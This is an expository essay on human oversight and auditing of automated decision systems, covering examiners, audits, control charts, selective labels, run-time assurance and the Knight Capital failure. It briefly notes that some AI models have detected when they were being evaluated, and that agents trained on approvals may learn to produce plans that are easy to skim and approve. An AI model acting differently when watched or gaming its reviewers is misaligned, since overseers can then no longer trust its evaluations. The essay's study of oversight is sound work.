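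This would move the argument to a time when people can examine the evidence, and it would reveal the flaws in an approval step like Cigna's before anyone relied on it. But Green goes too far when he claims that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. The amateur who sees that KataGo is about to lose its ring of stones is a counterexample. Green does want agencies to keep monitoring how people use the system, but a test before deployment can go out of date as the system improves, so the agency would also have to repeat the test after important updates.

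### Supporting the people at the gate

Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before working out what makes it effective. They say an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse commands, and when a command was clearly dangerous, they knew enough to do so. But many seem to have lacked sustained attention, which Sterz and colleagues count as part of self-control. A company could try to improve its reviewers' attention without making them better programmers.

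Mitchell and colleagues have collected ways to help people review actions carefully from research on automation and human-computer interaction. Overseers can record their own view before they see the system's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it. They can take compulsory breaks or rotate between tasks. Their employer can plant errors for them to find, and treat missed ones as a sign that someone needs rest or retraining. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the user makes one considered decision instead of twenty quick ones. The employer can also stop rewarding people for the number of decisions they approve.

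Reviewers have limited time to divide among these measures. An examiner who first forms her own view of a claim spends ten minutes doing so, so an office could ask this of her only for a few selected claims. Breaks take less time, but she learns nothing more about the claim from them. Measuring how long people take over each approval may reveal that they have stopped reading, but it is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and employees who know about it could wait before clicking. Users may also dislike features that make them think harder.

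Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They also doubt that training agents on human preferences will remove the need for oversight, because tired people's approvals make bad training data. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which reviewers will then approve even more readily.

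That last danger is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues have not observed it from start to finish. Their proposals also come from many different settings, and nobody has shown that adopting all of them would make an inattentive user of a coding agent reliable. The radiologists' results suggest they could help, because the radiologists found many more cancers when cancers were less rare. But most of the measures help overseers use ability they already have, so they would do much less for an examiner who reads every word of a back-injury claim and still reaches the wrong answer.

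### Who takes the blame

When an approved decision turns out badly, the person who approved it is easy to blame. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies that had supplied the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said they had done sloppy investigative work. The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

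The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a system over which she had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator's employer can praise the system for being more accurate than people and still blame her whenever it fails.

Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, someone is morally responsible only if she has the power, knowledge and self-control that effective oversight requires. One of their examples of lost self-control is a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. On that view, an employer who designs such a job cannot fairly put all the blame on the overseer for failing at it. An examiner with 29 seconds for each claim has a similar excuse for missing a mistake that would have taken ten minutes to find, but less of an excuse for ignoring the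 £40,000 bicycle.

Green would not excuse operators completely either, but he thinks their accountability should depend on whether the agency was right to use the algorithm and could reasonably expect them to oversee it. The AI Act likewise places its duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems. In the California case, the patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who had signed.

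## Audits after the decisions have taken effect

An examiner at an approval gate has seconds to judge a claim, before anyone knows how it will turn out. An auditor who reviews the same claim six months later can spend an hour on it, and by then the file may include the plumber's dated invoice. The auditor doesn't need to be better at judging claims than the examiner, because her job is easier. She has to estimate from a sample how often the system is wrong, rather than judge each decision in time to stop it.

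People often assess more capable judges by checking their decisions against the outcomes. For example, someone who knows no meteorology can count how often it rained on days that a forecaster predicted would be dry.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* imagines an insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while its reviewers cut their sample from 10% to 5%. The article treats this as weaker oversight, and more mistakes would get through, because 4,750 decisions a week would go unread instead of 900. But the insurer would have a more precise estimate of how often its system is wrong, because the reviewers would read 250 decisions instead of 100, and precision depends almost entirely on the number of cases in the sample, not on the percentage.

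### Outcomes, second opinions and procedures

The most direct audit compares decisions with outcomes. The auditor collects cases whose outcomes are known and counts those the system got wrong, so the auditor needs only enough skill to read the outcomes. The share of cases the system got wrong is the error rate used in the override condition.

Where outcomes are not yet known, auditors can re-decide a sample of cases, but the disagreements they find will include their own mistakes. If an examiner and the system made mistakes independently at the rates given earlier, they would disagree on about 59 of 1,000 re-decided claims. If the office reported 5.9% as the system's error rate, that figure would be nearly six times the true rate.

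The office can correct for this if it knows how often she errs. Call the system's error rate *p* (the *e* of earlier sections), the auditor's error rate *a* and the share of claims on which they disagree *d*. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so *d* = *p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to:

*p* = (*d* − *a*) / (1 − 2*a*)

With *d* at 5.9% and *a* at 5%, this gives the correct error rate of 1%. So a weaker judge can measure a stronger system's error rate without knowing which of the 59 disputed claims the system got wrong.

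The correction is sensitive to the examiner's own error rate, though. If her real rate were 5.5%, the same 59 disagreements would put the system's at about 0.45%. The estimate also varies by chance, so the office would need about 9,500 claims with known outcomes, or about 66,000 that she had re-decided, to estimate a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The office would do better to make the auditors more accurate by giving them an hour for each claim, letting two of them discuss it, or having them telephone the claimant.

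An auditor can also examine the process behind the decisions: the data the model learned from, the tests it passed, which version was running, how often people overrode it, and what they did when its results moved outside the accepted range. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's summary, regulators may ask an insurer for this kind of evidence, including its tests for changes in a model's performance. Twelve states were piloting a tool for such examinations in March 2026.

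At Cigna, an audit of the process would have examined who chose the diagnoses on the PxDx list and why. A single flaw in those choices could explain thousands of wrong refusals that an auditor reading the files one at a time might have taken for unrelated mistakes. But a company can keep excellent records of a bad system, so an auditor who finds the test reports complete still has to judge whether the tests would have revealed the mistakes that matter, and she may not know enough to do that.

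### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor recognises a share *s* of the errors she looks at. Each randomly chosen case then has a chance *ps* of giving her a finding. The chance that *n* cases give her none is (1 − *ps*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident of finding at least one error, she needs that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − *ps*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the size of the sample:

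*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*)

For small error rates this is close to 3/(*ps*). The exact figures, rounded up, are:

| System's error rate | Auditor recognises every error | Half of them | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 59,914 |

The 50 files that the claims office might pull each month are far too few. If the error rate were 1%, even an auditor who recognised every error would find no errors in about 61% of such audits. At ten minutes each, 2,995 claims would take one examiner about 62 working days, and 59,914 would take about five years.

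A clean audit limits only *ps*, the error rate *p* multiplied by the share *s* of errors that the auditor recognises. After 2,995 claims without a finding, an auditor who recognises every error can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%. If she recognises half of them, she can rule out only rates above 0.2%, and if she recognises one in twenty, only rates above 2%. If she recognises none, she will find nothing whether the system gets 1% of claims wrong or 40%. Bainbridge's limit applies here too, and the auditor's extra time does not remove it.

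An office could reach this position by improving its system. Once the supplier in the earlier example fixes the 20 daily mistakes that leave visible evidence, an auditor who relies on that evidence will report no mistakes while the other 80 continue. The office would need a better auditor or data on outcomes to find them.

An office will rarely know *s*, but it can estimate it by mixing known mistakes into the audit sample, much as Yin and colleagues proposed for reviewers. The sample needs a fair number of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. A sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items gives a steadier figure. Because a third of this sample is defective, compared with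 2% of all items, the auditor has to weight each group by its real share before drawing conclusions about the whole.

### Decisions that nobody flagged

An audit limited to cases that already look like trouble, such as complaints, overrides and flagged decisions, will miss any mistakes in the other cases. In the first section's example, an audit of only the 258 flagged claims would not find the 40 mistakes among the 9,742 that the checker passed, so the office could not work out the checker's hit rate.

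The number of detected mistakes can stay level while the total rises. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an institution responds only to the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose the claims office's volume doubles to 20,000 claims a day, its mistakes double from 100 to 200, and its overstretched checkers now catch 30% of them instead of 60%. The daily report still shows 60 mistakes, but the number undetected has risen from 40 to 140.

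Naito's model is theoretical and concerns places such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how much people submit. But there is some evidence that reviewers with less time detect less. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The claims office can measure its misses by auditing a random sample of the claims that passed. It would need to sample about 730 claims to be 95% confident of including at least one mistake. Each sampled claim represents about 13 of the claims that passed, so if a perfect auditor found three mistakes, the office would estimate 40 misses. That estimate is rough, since finding three mistakes is consistent with anywhere from about 8 to about 117 misses. Repeating the audit each day would soon narrow the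 range.

### An error rate that drifts

An audit describes a system as it was when it made the sampled decisions. Its findings can become outdated when suppliers update models, fraudsters find new tricks, or a wet winter changes the mix of claims. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined how organisations track such changes. Their report for NIST, the American standards institute, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. They argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because real use varies more than a test does and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

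The report sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what its wider effects are. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model is out of date, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The report does not supply these thresholds.

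Manufacturers have had a method for setting them since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for American telephone factories. The office audits a sample of the same size each week and plots the share of mistakes. It draws a line at the usual error rate and limits on either side, conventionally three standard deviations away. For an error rate *p* and a weekly sample of *n* cases, the limits are:

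*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a 1% error rate and a weekly sample of 1,000 claims, the upper limit is 1.94%. The office expects about 10 mistakes in each sample and investigates if it finds 20 or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, a sample will cross the limit by chance only about once in 300 weeks. If the error rate has doubled, each sample has a slightly better than even chance of crossing the limit, so the office will notice after about two weeks on average.

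A slower drift can go unnoticed for longer. If the rate rises to 1.5%, only about one week in eight will cross the limit. The office can catch this sooner by keeping a running total of how far each week's count is above or below 10. Random highs and lows tend to cancel out in that total, but a rate of 1.5% adds about five to it each week.

The chart compares a system only with its own past, so a system that has always made the same mistake will look stable. The line will also move if the auditors become stricter, which the office can test by having them audit some old files again. Outcomes can also arrive late. Rao and colleagues quote research describing ground truth for deployed systems as "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Last week's claims will look better than they were if most disputes have yet to arrive, so the office should compare each week's claims after the same amount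 of time.

The office can detect changes in the inputs without waiting for outcomes. If the share of claims with handwritten receipts doubles, it can see the increase the same day. It cannot tell from that alone whether the system has become less accurate, but it would know which claims to audit first.

The people Rao and colleagues heard from disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, who should do it, who should act on a problem, and how monitoring differs from an audit. They also warned that only unhappy users tend to answer automated requests for feedback, which makes the responses a poor substitute for a random sample.

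### Loans that nobody made

Some outcomes stay unknown however long the auditor waits. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and sees 35 of those borrowers default. Any number of the 300 applicants it refused might have repaid, so it made between 35 and 335 mistakes, an error rate between 3.5% and 33.5%.

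Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The labels, or known outcomes, are selective because the decisions determine which cases have them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. He could check whether a borrower repaid if a human officer had approved a loan that the company's model would have refused, but not if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made. The claims office has the opposite gap because it seldom hears about overpayments.

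The gap can also perpetuate a mistake. A lender could retrain its model only on accepted borrowers, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls a naive solution. If the model wrongly rates some group as a bad risk and rejects everyone in it, the new training data will contain no repayments from that group to correct the error.

Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial remedy, called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between human decision makers. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its officers at random, and the most lenient approves 90 in every 100 while a stricter one approves 70. The bank knows what happened to all 90 of the lenient officer's loans. It can use the model to reject the 20 with the highest predicted risk, then compare defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the stricter officer's 70. This does not test the model on the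 ten applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

Contraction requires several decision makers, and an organisation no longer has them when one automated system decides every case. The bank would then have to create the variety itself, perhaps by randomly approving one in fifty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting some extra defaults. A court could hardly randomly release defendants it considers dangerous.

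A court can, however, randomise the advice that judges receive. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release people on a signature or require cash bail. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in 948 hearings and decided without it in 943. Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post cash bail would have behaved well without it. But because chance determined which hearings included the recommendation, the proportion of people who would behave well should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's.

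Lending offers a simple example of the subtraction. Suppose a bank randomly splits 2,000 applicants into two equal groups and shows its officers the model's advice for only one group. Without the advice, the officers make 665 loans that are repaid and 35 that default. With it, they make 690 that are repaid and 30 that default. The advice has led to five fewer bad loans and 25 more good ones, or 30 fewer mistakes in total. The bank can calculate this without knowing how many of the applicants would have repaid a loan.

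In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The researchers could only put bounds on how well the algorithm would have done by itself, because they lacked outcomes for people whom it would have released but the judge required to post cash bail. There were 89 such people in the hearings without the recommendation. The bounds were still narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have made more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

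This is compatible with the finding by Angelova and colleagues that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, because they compared the two at equal release rates, whereas the Dane County comparison also counted it against the algorithm that it was harsher than the judges. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

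In breast screening, some of the missing outcomes become known later. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the woman gets a normal result and may develop symptoms before her next appointment. Doctors call a cancer found this way an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent at the screening, so not all of them are due to mistakes, but a method that misses more tumours should lead to more of them.

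The Swedish MASAI trial used this outcome to test AI support. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, those with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

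| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the medical term for the hit rate, and a specificity of 98.5% means a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20.

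AusDoc's headline overstates this result. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces them. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of more than 100,000 women was too small to settle the question. The reduction in work is clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less screen reading and that 29% more cancers were detected at screening in the AI-supported group.

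Screening found many more cancers, but interval cancers fell surprisingly little, if at all. Some of the extra tumours may have been so slow-growing that they would have caused symptoms only years later, or never. Researchers cannot identify these tumours from the trial, because doctors treat a cancer once they find it, and nobody sees what it would have done if left alone. No later event shows that a treatment was unnecessary in the way that an interval cancer can show that a tumour was missed.

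The trial still answered a question that no radiologist could have answered by rereading the mammograms as they came in. But at least one radiologist read every image, so the trial's results are no evidence for letting the AI work alone. The results also came more than three years after the last woman had joined, and a supplier could have changed its software several times by then.

### Mistakes that an audit cannot repair or find

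An audit mostly helps the people whose cases come next. If the claims system's error rate doubles to 2% and the control chart takes ten working days to show it, the office will have made 1,000 extra mistakes by then. It can reopen those claims and pay the people it should have paid, but some may already have sold the house or borrowed at a high rate to mend the roof. The RAF's board of inquiry established that the Patriot's criteria were too broad only after the Tornado's crew had died. Where harm is irreversible, something has to stop the system before it acts, which is the purpose of fixed limits.

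Other mistakes leave no outcome to compare with the decision. Rao and colleagues quote a concern that the harm from a system might be spread over thousands of people and be unobservable in any one of them. Suppose the claims system relies on an old price list and underpays every water-damage claim by £15. Claimants do not know the right figure, so they do not complain, and no later event reveals the shortfall. An examiner re-deciding the claims might put a £15 difference down to rounding, but an auditor checking the process could, if she thought to look, find the old price list in an afternoon.

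An audit of any size will also miss a mistake that its own standard defines as correct, such as the hospital patient's refusal under the 30-day rule.

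## Fixed limits, automatic shutdown and hand-over to a person

People can take months to choose a fixed limit, and a simple mechanism then enforces it as fast as the system acts. Nobody has to judge each decision in real time.

Suppose the claims office bars its system from paying more than £20,000 on any claim and sends larger claims to an examiner. This prevents errors such as paying £40,000 for a bicycle. Checking a payment against the limit requires no skill at judging claims, so the limit still works even if the system becomes much better than the examiners. But if a fault adds £500 to each of a thousand small payments, the office loses £500,000 even though no payment comes near the limit. The limit also doesn't stop the system from wrongly refusing every claim.

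The office could add limits on the day's total payments, on payments to any one bank account and on the share of claims refused. These limits need to be loose enough to allow for unusual days. If the office pays £8 million on a normal day and £12 million after a storm, a daily limit of £12 million would allow an extra £4 million in wrong payments on a normal day.

A tighter limit catches more mistakes, but it also blocks more good decisions. If 30 honest claims a day exceed £20,000, an examiner needs five hours to deal with them. If the office lowers the limit to £5,000 and 600 honest claims a day exceed it, the work takes 100 hours and claimants wait longer for their money. The examiners are again approving the decisions of a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. In Go, a rule against moves that professionals rarely play would have blocked AlphaGo's move 37.

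### Switching while recovery is still possible

Blocking a payment is easy because the money stays where it is, but a moving machine takes time to stop. Its limit therefore has to take effect before the machine reaches the boundary. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an arrangement for this called Simplex. It is one of the methods known as run-time assurance, which check a system's commands while it operates and replace unsafe ones.

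Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is new and sophisticated, while its second controller uses methods from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

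A monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It receives the complex controller's next command.
2. It predicts the state the machine would be in after that command.
3. It calculates whether the backup, starting from that state, could keep the machine within its limits from then on.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it switches control to the backup.

The third step is necessary because a machine can be within its limits when it is already too late to save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall, whose brakes slow it at a rate *a*, the backup can still stop it if:

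*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour), with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 56 metres to stop. The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to add a margin based on that time and how fast the state can change. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car might be gaining 4 metres per second every second, it has to start braking when about 61 metres remain.

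If the car starts where the backup can stop it, and the monitor blocks every command that would take it out of that region, the backup can always stop it. This holds however the complex controller chooses its commands, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when somebody changes that controller. An examiner's overrides, by contrast, can start doing harm after a software update.

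Sha's principle is that a command can be safe to carry out even when nobody can tell whether it is correct, as long as the machine can recover from the result. The monitor avoids Bainbridge's problem because it never has to make the decision again. But it only protects against the dangers its designers specified, so a monitor designed to prevent crashes would not stop a car that is driving safely to the wrong city.

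The guarantee also depends on the prediction being accurate. If the designers assumed a dry road and the road is icy, 61 metres is not enough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the backup and the switching mechanism must run correctly in every cycle, because the original Simplex design covers faults only in the complex controller. For complicated machines, engineers may be able to calculate only part of the region from which the backup can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes quick checks against a fixed region as conservative for many such machines, meaning they switch to the backup earlier than necessary.

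Nobody has an equation like the car's for the coding agent that is about to delete a folder. A programmer could still set a rule that the agent may delete only files that have a copy elsewhere, which would let the programmer undo a mistaken deletion.

### A system that takes over from the pilot

Sometimes the controller that nobody can verify is a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, note that the system had been on these jets for less than two years.

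The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference matters because pilots can turn the system off, and one of them told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

In 1995, researchers tested how late the system could act by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a system that waits that long rarely interrupts a good decision. Few organisations can calculate the last safe moment so precisely, so most have to choose between stopping too early and stopping too late.

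### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm ultimately lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

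The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for the router to replace Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code to them, and nobody checked the work.

Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg. So when new orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending smaller orders to the exchanges, even after the customers' orders had been filled.

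Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on trade size would probably have let them through, like the thousand small overpayments at the claims office. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. But the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading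 was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started running on those too.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion and, if they grew steadily, passed $2 million in about a second. No employee could have reacted that fast, but an automatic stop might have prevented nearly all the loss. It might also have halted trading unnecessarily on other days, because the account was not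 reserved for errors.

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but the limits did not count unfilled orders already sent to the exchanges. Such orders can still enlarge a position after a limit has stopped new ones. If they could add $5 million, a limit meant to hold the position to $20 million has to stop new orders at $15 million.

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Its market access rule requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to:

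- block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, counting all of its orders together;
- block erroneous orders, including those that exceed limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates;
- ensure that the broker meets its other regulatory requirements.

The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The requirements on totals, short periods and duplicates address the weakness of checking orders one at a time. The broker still has to choose suitable thresholds and anticipate how its systems could fail.

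Knight's first review mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the rule.

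### Stopping or taking over

After a limit stops a system, somebody has to deal with the work it was doing. Knight could have disconnected its router and sorted out the unwanted shares later. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown for a process that can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she opposed building the plant.

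An aircraft has to keep flying, so its crew must take over when the autopilot can no longer control it. Bainbridge suggested that operators could sometimes gain time by using responses they had practised until they no longer had to think about them. The claims office can safely stop for an hour, but stopping for a day leaves 10,000 people waiting, and ten examiners can decide only 480 claims a day by hand.

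Unlike someone checking a working system, a person who takes over from a broken one does not have to judge better than the system normally does. An examiner who gets 5% of claims wrong is a poor judge of a system that gets 1% wrong, but she is much better than a system that has broken down. To take over, she needs to know what has gone wrong and still be able to do the job.

### Faults that automation hides

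Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault. This happened on a China Airlines 747 in 1985. Its outer right engine slowly lost power, which would normally have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could do no more. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

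The cognitive scientist Donald Norman recounts this case in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989). He argues that the problem was that the autopilot gave the crew no indication of what it was doing, rather than automation as such. If the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead, Norman suggests, the first officer would probably have remarked that he kept having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the reason.

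Norman also describes a 1979 commuter aircraft crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated during the landing, and may already have been dead. He rarely answered his first officer, so his silence did not seem unusual. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be similarly incapacitated, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

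In another of his cases, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak when the second officer mentioned a gauge reading he did not understand. His remark led the captain to notice that the control wheel was turned to one side. The crew then switched off the autopilot, felt the aircraft start to roll and found that they were losing a large amount of fuel.

These cases show that poor communication can cause such accidents with or without automation. Norman and Bainbridge disagree less than his title suggests, since she also wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes. But better feedback is hard to design. During the fuel leak, the autopilot was visibly turning the wheel, but both pilots overlooked it. Knight's staff did not act on any of the 97 messages they received. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to present such information well, and he thought giving every instrument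 its own alarm made matters worse.

Norman's argument applies to fixed limits too, because a limit that does nothing until it trips gives the person taking over no time to prepare. The claims office could show its examiners how much of the daily limit the system has used, and alert them if half is gone by ten in the morning. The examiners would then have some idea of the problem before payments stopped.

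### Skills that fade without practice

Even an operator who knows what is happening may have lost the skill to deal with it. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. When he takes over and the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged a correction. He also takes over mostly when something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

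Knowledge also fades, and Bainbridge thought that people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Many monitors of her day had run their plants by hand, and she reported concern that automated systems depended on skills the next generation of monitors would not have.

Budzyń and colleagues recently studied several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that, in procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of cases before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill but does not prove one. The study was observational, and the drop could partly reflect less effort or differences in the patients, such as how many had adenomas.

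Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why an organisation might let such skills decline even if it bears the full cost of its mistakes. People and an automated checker look for errors together. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, their combined hit rate is:

hit rate = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

*K* measures the staff's trained skill and *G* the information from the checker. The 0.25 represents what people could detect without special training, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for by weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that had gone a long time without a checker failure:

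| Automated checker | Staff skill (*K*) | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are illustrative values from the model, not measurements of a real workplace. With the best checker, *G* is 16. Because extra information has diminishing value, one more unit of human skill would raise the hit rate by only about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, compared with about 16 points when it fails. Since failures are uncommon, the organisation saves money by ending routine practice.

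That may be a sensible choice. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But this assumes that errors are no more common when the checker is down. If a software change both disables the checker and introduces new errors, staff face the most errors when they are least able to find them. The model also assumes that people know the checker has failed.

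During a failure, staff can compensate by holding back more of the work they doubt. If the organisation with the best checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, its initial hit rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. Retraining takes longer to help. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they have to start with about 37% more skill than required to stay above the required level until then (1/0.9³ = 1.37).

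Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

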